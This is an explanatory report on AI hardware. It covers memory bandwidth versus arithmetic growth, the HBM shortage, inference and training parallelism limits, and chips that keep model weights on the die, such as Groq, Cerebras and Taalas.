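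Gholami and colleagues estimate that, over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold in each two-year period. Compounded over the 20 years, those rates give increases of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. The memory capacity of a single GPU doubled every two years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) finds a similar gap when numerical precision is held constant. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

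The table converts these figures to yearly growth and adds two comparisons of 16-bit speed.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware over 20 years, with capacity for GPUs | 73% | 26% | 41% |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022, 64-bit | 55% | 33% | Not listed |
| Google's second to seventh TPU, 2017–2025, 16-bit | 63% | 37% | 36% |
| Nvidia H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026, 16-bit | 41% | 60% | 38% |

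One reason for the long-run gap is that an ordinary chip connects to its memory along its edges, while arithmetic units fill its whole area. HBM eased this limit with thousands of short connections. According to Ma and Patterson, the bandwidth of one HBM stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, or about 24% a year. Nvidia also increased the number of stacks per GPU, from five on the H100 to eight on Rubin.

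Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth to keep widening, but at 16 bits it narrowed between the H100 and Rubin. An H100 needs a batch of about 300 users to become compute-bound on the weights, at either 16 or 8 bits. Rubin needs about 180 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it needs about 570, based on Nvidia's peak of 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference, or about 400, based on the 35,000 trillion Nvidia lists for training. So for a developer who uses the lowest precision available, arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth over these four years, despite large increases in bandwidth.

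Industry totals also show memory gaining on arithmetic recently. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and grows 4.1-fold a year, though much of that growth comes from selling more chips. A November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's findings page, *AI chips*, offers a more direct comparison. It reports that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index of agentic inference capacity counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so a forecast based only on operations per second would have underestimated its growth that year.

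### The HBM shortage

Recent gains in bandwidth have depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and manufacturers can't supply enough of it. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, found that an HBM shortage began in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and prices rose sharply in early 2026.

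Making more HBM also reduces the supply of other memory. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs.

HBM was already getting more expensive before the spike. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. From 2022 to 2025, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. DRAM density is also improving more slowly. Quadrupling it used to take three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

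Manufacturers can end a shortage by building more factories, so a shortage is weaker evidence of a lasting limit than the slowdown in density. Ma and Patterson propose several new kinds of memory. High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips as HBM stacks DRAM, and would hold about ten times as much at a similar bandwidth. Frequent rewriting wears flash out, so it could hold weights but not the key-value cache. Another approach stacks memory directly on the processor and connects the two across their whole surface, but the stack is harder to cool. Some companies avoid off-chip memory and keep the model in SRAM.

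### Doing more with the same memory

Developers can also reduce how much data a chip reads for each token. With 4-bit weights, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, and the limit for one user on an H100 rises from 209 to about 840 tokens per second. Gholami and colleagues consider 4-bit inference relatively easy, with little loss of accuracy, but find it much harder to use fewer bits.

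The speedup from smaller weights depends on how efficiently the software uses them. Chen tried three 4-bit methods on the L4, where 16-bit decoding took 62 milliseconds per token. The first reduced the time to 59 milliseconds, the second to 45 and the third to 17. Only the third came close to the fourfold speedup expected from weights a quarter the size.

Model designers have also reduced the cache. In Llama 2 7B, every attention head has its own keys and values, and the cache takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens. Llama 3 8B shares them among groups of heads and needs a quarter as much. DeepSeek's models store keys and values in compressed form, which cuts the cache about tenfold compared with the older design.

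Another method is to read only part of the cache. If the cache makes up a fraction c of the memory traffic and the chip reads a fraction r of the cache, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − c(1 − r)). For the 64 users in the earlier example, c is 68%, so reading a quarter of the cache would roughly double the speed. This formula is only approximate. In tests for *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention*, the model with the smallest predicted speed-up had the largest measured one.

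Speculative decoding lets a chip use each weight for several tokens even with a single user. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. If it accepts each proposal with probability a and the draft model makes k proposals, the expected number of tokens per pass is:

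(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

If the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If the draft model is a tenth the size of the large one, running it four times adds 40% to the memory traffic, so the overall speed-up is about 2.4 times. The gain is smaller when the draft model often guesses wrong or when batches are large, because large batches already reuse the weights.

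These methods raise output substantially without new hardware, but other changes in AI models increase the demand for memory. Models that reason at length before answering build up large caches, and models with many experts reuse each weight less. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. To use each expert's weights 300 times per step, a server would need a batch of about 9,600 tokens. However, Ma and Patterson expect diffusion language models, which write many tokens at once and then refine them, to increase only the demand for arithmetic. A switch to such models would therefore weaken the case for building hardware around memory.

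### Training is different

Training processes many tokens together, so it reuses weights much as prefill does. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations. At 16 bits, the chip has to move at least 6n² bytes for the two inputs and the result, which gives an intensity of n/3 operations per byte. With n = 4,096, that is about 1,365, well above the 300 an H100 needs. Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a better guide to training than to text generation. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model generates long answers during training.

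Memory capacity can still limit training because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of space. Gholami and colleagues describe a method that discards most of these results and recalculates them when needed, which can cut memory use up to fivefold for about 20% more arithmetic. Even so, the largest models don't fit on one chip, so training speed also depends on the links between chips, which have improved even more slowly than memory.

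## What limits a computer made of many chips?

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100 GPU. The amount of arithmetic in training is an even stronger reason to use many chips. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which Meta spread over 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Each GPU therefore averaged about 400 trillion operations per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that rate, a single GPU would have needed about 3,200 years.

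Later runs have been larger. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released the model in July 2025. Finishing the run in three months at the same 40% would take about 160,000 H100s. These chips have to exchange results at every training step, and the amount they send depends on how developers divide the work.

### Dividing the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group then computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a change in each weight would affect the error. Before they adjust the weights, the groups must add up their gradients and share the total with every group, an operation called an all-reduce. Each group receives nearly two numbers per weight during this operation, half of them partial sums and half final totals.

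Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. One chip runs the first few layers and sends its results to the next chip, which amounts to one list of numbers per token. In the backward pass a list of the same length returns. The traffic is light, but chips sit idle while they wait for work to reach them. If the pipeline has p stages and developers cut the batch into m pieces, the idle share of the time is:

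(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages and an undivided batch, chips are idle 88% of the time. Splitting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18%, but each chip then has to read its weights from memory more often. A newer schedule removes the idle gaps by moving some of the gradient calculations into them.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Each chip then has only part of each sum, so the chips need an all-reduce inside every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass.

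*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for this traffic. Suppose a model has N weights in L blocks of two matrices each, passes lists of d numbers between blocks, and trains on batches of b tokens. The table shows how many numbers are sent in each step when the work is split k ways. The example uses 121 billion weights, 100 blocks, lists of 12,288 numbers, batches of 4 million tokens and an eight-way split.

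| Division | Numbers sent per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By data | 2N(k − 1) | 1.7 trillion |
| By layer | 2bd(k − 1) | 0.7 trillion |
| Within a layer | 4Lbd(k − 1) | 138 trillion |

Splitting within a layer sends 200 times as much data as splitting by layer. With 16-bit values, each of the eight GPUs receives 34 terabytes per step. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs in a server, delivers about 450 gigabytes per second to each H100, so the transfer would take 76 seconds. InfiniBand, a common network between servers, delivers about 50 gigabytes per second to each GPU, so the transfer would take more than 11 minutes. The arithmetic takes about 15 minutes at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. If the GPUs can't calculate while they wait for data, communication adds 8% to the step's time over NVLink and 76% over InfiniBand.

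Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta arranges the other forms of parallelism. Data-parallel groups exchange large amounts of data over the slower links, but most of that transfer happens while the GPUs are calculating. Models with experts can also be split by placing different experts on different chips.

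Large runs combine all these methods because the traffic from any one of them grows too fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that total traffic in a very large cluster is lowest when the number of copies and the number of pipeline stages each grow as the fourth root of the number of GPUs, and the number of GPUs sharing each layer grows as the square root. A cluster 10,000 times as large would then have 10 times as many copies, 10 times as many stages and 100 times as many GPUs sharing each layer.

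### Amdahl's law in a cluster

Amdahl's law, which limited the benefit of the neural chips of the 1990s, also limits the benefit of adding chips, because the part of a job that can't be divided takes the same time however many chips there are. If 0.1% of a training step can't be divided, a thousand chips run the step 500 times as fast as one chip, and 100,000 chips run it 990 times as fast, but no number of chips can run it 1,000 times as fast.

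Developers can partly avoid this limit by using larger batches on larger clusters, though communication still takes time. In a small experiment for *The Life of a Token* (2026), each GPU kept the same amount of work as the cluster grew. Seven GPUs trained 4.7 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 67%. Exchanging gradients took about 15% of each step with two GPUs and 24% with seven.

Good engineering matters more than the number of chips in a computer with thousands of them. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80% efficiency on 4,096 GPUs for a model with 70 billion weights, in a test where the total amount of work stayed fixed as GPUs were added. This required changes to the model, the communication software and the network settings.

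### Bandwidth and latency

The time to deliver a message is roughly:

latency + bytes / bandwidth

Latency is the delay before any data arrives. With a latency of 1 microsecond and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a 1-megabyte message takes 21 microseconds, nearly all of it spent transferring the data, while a 1-kilobyte message takes 1.02 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. The team that trained the 70-billion-weight model found that its training runs sent many small messages, whose latencies added up even where the network had bandwidth to spare.

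Adding chips and links to a cluster speeds up training when bandwidth is the limit, but not when latency is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the limit, the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of its size. Doubling the cluster would still make training about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast.

Latency also rises with distance. In Meta's clusters of over 100,000 GPUs, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone of the same building 15 times as long, and one to another building 30 times as long, according to Si and colleagues. *X-MoE* (2025) found a similar effect on Frontier, a US supercomputer. The delay when every GPU sends data to every other was stable from 32 to 256 GPUs, then rose sharply. A rack holds up to 256 GPUs, and the researchers suspect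 that traffic between racks ran into congestion from other users' jobs.

Latency matters even more when a model generates text across several servers, because the messages are small. Meta's improved communication software shortened the training steps of its Llama 4 models by up to 12%, but it cut the time to generate text by 15% to 80%.

### When training would reach the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a training run could get before these delays became serious. Their main case is a three-month run on servers with eight H100s each, linked by InfiniBand. They assume developers train on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also assume the largest useful batch grows only as the sixth root of total computing.

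The first limit comes from bandwidth. A server with C multiply-accumulates per second that receives B numbers per second can keep its arithmetic units busy only if its block of each weight matrix measures at least this much on a side:

4C / 3B

For eight H100s, C is about 4 × 10¹⁵ and B is 2 × 10¹¹, so the block needs about 26,400 rows and columns. Larger runs need more servers to finish on time, which leaves each server with a smaller piece of the work. Memory bandwidth sets another minimum of 591 tokens at a time. With both minimums, 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens, the paper's formula gives a largest efficient run of 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations. In a more detailed simulation, utilization falls below 80% of a single GPU's at 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The paper's abstract rounds this to about 10²⁸.

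Latency sets the second limit, which simple arithmetic can check:

1. Each block takes four matrix multiplications in sequence, two forward and two backward. At 9 microseconds each, 100 blocks take at least 3.6 milliseconds per step.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, it can have about 430 trillion weights.
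5. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 2.2 × 10³¹ in all.

The abstract gives this limit as about 10³¹. Beyond it, no number of H100s could finish the run in three months.

Both results are rough. They scale with the square of the batch size, of the training time and of the number of blocks, so doubling the batch size would quadruple them and extending the run to nine months would raise them ninefold. The model also assumes that no GPU fails. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need at least 2.6 million H100s, and at the same rate per GPU, interruptions would occur about every 70 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider such failures manageable, and Meta has since built software that lets training continue when some GPUs drop out.

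Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4, training runs would reach 10²⁸ operations after:

ln(20) / ln(5) ≈ 1.9 years

That means mid-2027, with 2 × 10²⁸ following in late 2027 and the latency limit in early 2032.

Growth in training compute may already have slowed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is about twice the total for Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, whereas the trend of fivefold growth a year implies 6.5 times as much. Even if that trend resumed, training runs would not reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations until mid-2028.

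Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers one explanation, that companies use much of their computing for experiments with training methods. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects this source of growth could run out around 2027.

Construction plans suggest similar dates. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Meta's Hyperion, with a planned capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ under the same conditions.

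### A second estimate of the latency limit

In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI estimated how delays within each training step limit the size of a run. It allowed 4.5 microseconds to start and finish a small matrix multiplication and 9.2 microseconds to combine results within a server. Each layer incurs both delays eight times per step, which adds up to at least 110 microseconds. Epoch rounded this up to 120 and calculated that a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could use at most 6 × 10³¹ operations.

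Combining results across 16 servers raises each delay to about 50 microseconds and lowers the largest possible run to 7 × 10³⁰. After allowing for uncertainty and for batches that grow with the model, Epoch AI gave a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³². This agrees with the other estimate but isn't independent of it, because Epoch took the 4.5 microseconds from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurements and both estimates use 20 tokens per weight.

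Epoch expected electric power and chip production to limit training runs to around 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, well below the limit set by latency. Cost could also limit training, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Nobody has tested either limit in practice, because the largest known runs are still 10 to 20 times smaller than 10²⁸ operations. Meta's measurements suggest that the model of data movement may be optimistic. The model assumes a uniform network between servers, but Meta's network has higher latency and less bandwidth per GPU between zones and buildings. However, developers can use the longest links for data parallelism, which incurs the delay only about twice per step.

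### How architecture moves the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The table shows the largest training run that stays above 80% of a single GPU's utilization. The last column is for mixture-of-experts models.

| Hardware | Ordinary model | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
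| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Each improvement alone raises the limit for an ordinary model 5- to 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. Once the network is fast enough, latency becomes the bottleneck, and vice versa.

Chip makers have moved closer to the third row by linking more GPUs at high speed. NVLink connected eight H100s in a server, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a rack, so developers can split layers among more chips before any traffic must use the slower network. Wafer-sized chips go further by connecting many processors on one piece of silicon. But training a frontier model would take many wafers, and the links between them would have the same limits.

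Optical links provide high bandwidth over longer distances than copper cables, which can carry the fastest signals for only a few meters. Large clusters therefore already use optical fiber between racks. Engineers are now moving the parts that convert electrical signals to light closer to the processor, which saves energy and leaves room for more links. Fiber barely reduces latency, because light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter through it, roughly as long as a signal in copper, so a kilometer of fiber between two buildings adds 5 microseconds. Photonic computing, which does the arithmetic itself with light, is much further from widespread use than optical links, and Patel and Singh judge it not yet ready for production at frontier scale.

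Changes to training could move the limits further than better links. A larger batch means fewer steps in sequence, but the benefit shrinks as the gradient becomes more precise. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the progress made in one step is:

greatest possible progress / (1 + c/b)

Here b is the batch size and c is a constant that rises as the model improves. A batch of size c achieves half the greatest possible progress. A batch four times as large achieves 80%, so four times the arithmetic yields 1.6 times the progress. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the best batch size grew as about the cube root of computing, twice the exponent in the main case. If that continued, the limit for efficient training would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Using fewer, wider layers would also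 raise the limit, but researchers know little about how much this would reduce a model's quality.

Developers can also make chips communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the largest model tested had only 400 million weights. Such methods make it easier to train across distant data centers, where bandwidth is scarce. They help less with latency within a group, because its chips still have to work through the layers in order at every step.

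## What is gained by keeping the whole model on the chip?

When a language model generates text for one user, a GPU spends nearly all its time fetching weights from HBM. Chips from several companies, and IBM's research chip NorthPole, avoid that wait by storing the weights on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. On-chip memory takes far more area per bit than HBM, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. The most specialized design saves space by making the weights permanent.

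### Groq's fixed schedule

Jonathan Ross, a former TPU engineer at Google, founded Groq to build inference chips that hold weights in SRAM. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025, in a deal reported at $20 billion, and now sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips designed to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

Each chip can read its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, about 45 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. *Nvidia Inference* (2026) puts the chip's peak at 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so it must do 8 operations per byte read to reach that peak. Decoding takes two operations per 8-bit weight for each user, so serving four users at once is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, compared with about 300 on an H100.

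A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, schedules the work of Groq's chips in advance. According to Nvidia, it assigns every calculation and every transfer between chips to a particular clock cycle. On an ordinary network, a chip sends a request and waits for confirmation before it sends data, and other traffic may delay the message. Groq's chips skip these steps and send data in small pieces of 320 bytes, so a chip can pass on the first part of a result while it calculates the rest.

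A system that splits each layer among many chips to speed up one user's answer sends many small messages. Most of their delay is latency, which the fixed schedule shortens.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured the rack at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with 100,000 tokens of context. At 10,000 tokens of context the speed was almost the same. The next-fastest public service reached about 870, but Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that Nvidia's system handled one request at a time, while its competitors' services were shared with other customers. Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second on stage and described that figure as self-reported.

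At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. If all 256 chips read at once, they could read their entire memory in 3.3 microseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore accounts for little of the time if the work is spread evenly across the rack. The rest probably goes to calculating and combining results in each layer.

### A processor the size of a wafer

Chip makers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras makes almost the whole wafer into one processor, with an area of about 46,000 square millimeters. Its third-generation wafer has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, nearly 90 times as much as one of Groq's chips has.

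Every wafer has defects, which is why earlier attempts to build a wafer-sized processor failed, including one led by Gene Amdahl in the 1980s. Cerebras gives its wafer spare cores and routes data around the defective ones, according to *Cerebras*, a newsletter article on the company. Adaptive Solutions did much the same with its CNAPS chips in the 1990s.

A Cerebras wafer can load any model that fits, and it can also train models. Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 tokens per second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B. The wafer draws about 15 kilowatts, roughly 20 times as much as an H100. The newer CS-4 system delivers twice as much power to each wafer, and Cerebras claims up to twice the performance, so energy efficiency may not have improved much.

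OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that runs on them at over 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI has since used Cerebras hardware to run a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model.

Memory remains the main constraint. A CS-4 rack has three wafers with 132 gigabytes between them, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Cerebras can't simply add SRAM, because logic and memory already fill the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's talk at the same conference, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4. The stack would hold larger models, but the wafer's heat will make it hard to cool. Cerebras expects its 2027 system, the CS-5, to reach 10,000 tokens per second per user on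 small models and 5,000 on the largest ones.

### Building the model into the circuits

Etched, a startup valued at $10.3 billion, falls between these programmable chips and a fully hardwired one. It builds chips only for inference on transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. The design it announced in 2024 still loads its weights from HBM, so it can run any transformer that fits but remains limited by memory bandwidth. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *$10 billion startup gets SK Hynix backing to build a transformer* that the memory maker SK Hynix has invested in the company.

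Taalas, a company in Toronto, goes furthest by storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM on its HC1 chip. The contents of mask ROM depend on the pattern of metal printed during manufacturing. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that one transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication, though he has not disclosed how. SRAM on the chip holds the key-value cache and the small add-on sets of weights.

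The chip measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest size that current equipment can print, and has 53 billion transistors. Taalas made it with an older 6-nanometer process. The card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts and needs only air cooling.

Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. At 16 billion operations per token, that comes to about 270 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of the H100's 16-bit peak. The HC1 is fast because its circuits don't have to wait for weights to arrive from separate memory. A chip that kept the same model in separate memory, at 4 bits per weight, would need 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to match that speed, about three times what a Rubin GPU has.

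Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The company plans to use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers in its second generation, the HC2.

Independent evidence covers only the speed. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public chatbot, close to the claimed speed. It notes that no outside laboratory had published measurements at the launch in February 2026. The chatbot test can't confirm the power draw or show how much the coarse weights reduce quality on harder tasks.

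Taalas claims that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, which reaches about 230 tokens per second by Nvidia's own figures. Part of that gap may come from a difference in weight precision. If the H200 figure is for 16-bit weights, switching to 4-bit weights could make the GPU up to four times as fast and reduce the HC1's lead to about 18-fold.

### How many chips a large model needs

The number of chips needed to hold a model's weights is:

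weights × bits per weight / (8 × bytes of memory per chip)

The table rounds the results up. It uses 8-bit weights for the three programmable chips and Taalas's own figures for the number of weights on each of its chips.

| Chip | Weights per chip | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 | 0.5 billion | 140 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 billion | 2 | 23 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 9 | 125 |
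| Taalas HC2 (planned) | About 20 billion | 4 | 50 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 billion | 1 | 4 |

A trillion weights would fill eight Groq racks or eight Cerebras racks, while a single NVL72 rack could hold 20 copies. Using 4-bit weights would halve the hardware needed, to about 1,000 Groq chips or 12 Cerebras wafers.

By making the weights permanent, Taalas fits about five times as many into a given area of the HC1 as a Cerebras wafer could hold in SRAM. With 4-bit weights, the wafer could hold about 1.9 billion weights per 1,000 square millimeters, while the HC1 holds 9.8 billion in the same area.

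Taalas's claims for larger models depend on the HC2. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* repeats the company's figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. The newsletter article *Taalas HC1* describes this figure as a simulation. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so fitting it on 30 chips would require more than 22 billion weights per chip. The same model would take 84 HC1 chips. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would have to make about 30 versions for the HC2 system.

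Conversations also take up memory. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so by the formula given earlier, every token adds about 328 kilobytes to its cache at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes, or three-quarters of the memory on a wafer or all of the memory on 66 Groq chips. Two wafers that hold the model at 8 bits have 18 gigabytes left, enough for about 55,000 tokens shared among all their users. A system that serves many long conversations therefore needs far more chips than the table shows.

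Links between chips are a smaller problem for Cerebras, because each wafer holds whole layers and passes on only one list of numbers per token. For Llama 3.1 70B, that list is 16 kilobytes. Cerebras reports a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second per wafer and a latency of 2 microseconds, so each transfer takes about 2.05 microseconds. Passing a token through 23 wafers would add about 45 microseconds, roughly a quarter of the 200 microseconds available per token at 5,000 tokens per second.

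### Speed for one user and total output

A service can be very fast for each user and still produce few tokens per dollar. On a GPU, the batch size sets the balance between speed per user and tokens per dollar.

The roofline model shows how much this choice affects the comparison with the HC1. Taalas's benchmark uses 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so each user's cache holds about 1,500 tokens on average during generation. With 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, an H100 can hold the caches of about 730 such users at once. The table gives the H100's theoretical limits and Taalas's claim for the HC1. Energy per token is the rated power of the chip or card divided by tokens per second.

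| | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one user | 414 | 414 | 1.7 |
| H100, 730 users | 42 | 30,700 | 0.023 |
| HC1, claimed | 17,000 | At least 17,000 | 0.012 |

For one user, the HC1 is about 41 times as fast as the H100 and uses about 1/140 as much energy per token. When the H100 runs a full batch, the HC1 uses half as much energy per token, and the H100 produces more tokens in total. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer GPUs are more efficient. But a real H100 would fall well short of the limits used in this comparison, and Taalas may be able to serve several users at once at a higher total speed than it has published.

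If the wafer drew 15 kilowatts to serve a single user at 1,936 tokens per second, each token would take 7.7 joules, more than on the H100. Cerebras also has to share its hardware among many users to keep costs down.

Cost claims are harder to compare. Taalas has not announced a price for the HC1, but says it costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, gives Taalas's claimed cost as 0.75 cents per million tokens and puts Nvidia's Blackwell at roughly 2 cents on comparable models. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* puts GPUs at 20 to 49 cents. Differences in batch size and model could account for much of the variation in these GPU figures, so the size of Taalas's advantage depends on which GPU service a buyer would otherwise use.

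The claimed cost also depends on how busy the chip is. An HC1 that generates 17,000 tokens per second all year produces about 536 billion tokens, which cost about $4,000 at 0.75 cents per million. Most of that must be fixed costs such as hardware, since the electricity would cost only a few hundred dollars. If the card were busy 38% of the time, its cost would rise to about 2 cents per million tokens, the same as the Blackwell estimate. An operator can switch an idle GPU to another model, but an HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B.

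Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument in January 2026. He acknowledged SRAM-based chips can be extremely fast for some work, but said flexible chips make better economic sense in a data center that runs many kinds of jobs.

Nvidia now sells both GPUs and Groq chips. It claims that Rubin GPUs and Groq racks together produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 system, according to daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*. That figure applies at 400 tokens per second per user, a speed at which GPUs have to use small batches. Because the baseline is an older generation, the figure doesn't show how much the Groq chips add to Rubin.

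Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt and send the key-value cache to the Groq chips, which write the whole answer.
- The GPUs keep the cache and calculate attention, while the Groq chips handle the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. The two exchange data at every layer that uses full attention.
- For speculative decoding, the Groq chips run the draft model and the GPUs run the large one.

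The last two let a rack speed up a model too large for its SRAM. Other makers are also combining their chips with GPUs. AMD and Cerebras offer a system in which AMD's GPUs process prompts and the wafer generates tokens. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. It plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, as 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. These arrangements suggest that the makers see on-chip designs mainly as a way to sell fast responses, while GPUs do the work that needs large memory or large batches.

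### Two months to make a chip, seven weeks at the top

A hardwired chip can become obsolete along with its model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into working cards in two months, because it changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers. But the median leader on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has stayed on top for only about seven weeks. Even if Taalas received the weights on the day of release, a typical leader would be overtaken before the first cards were ready.

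A developer that ordered chips for its own model could send the weights before release, but would then have to stop changing them two months early. The two-month figure is still unproven. Llama 3.1 8B was about 19 months old when Taalas presented the HC1, although much of that time went into developing the first chip.

Taalas replies that many customers don't need the leading model. According to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), Bajic argues that the approach is economically viable if customers accept a model at least three months old, and points to continuing demand for GPT-3.5. *Hardwired* adds that companies often keep one version of a model for months or years because they have built software around it and tested its answers. Some users also objected when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5 from an earlier model they liked.

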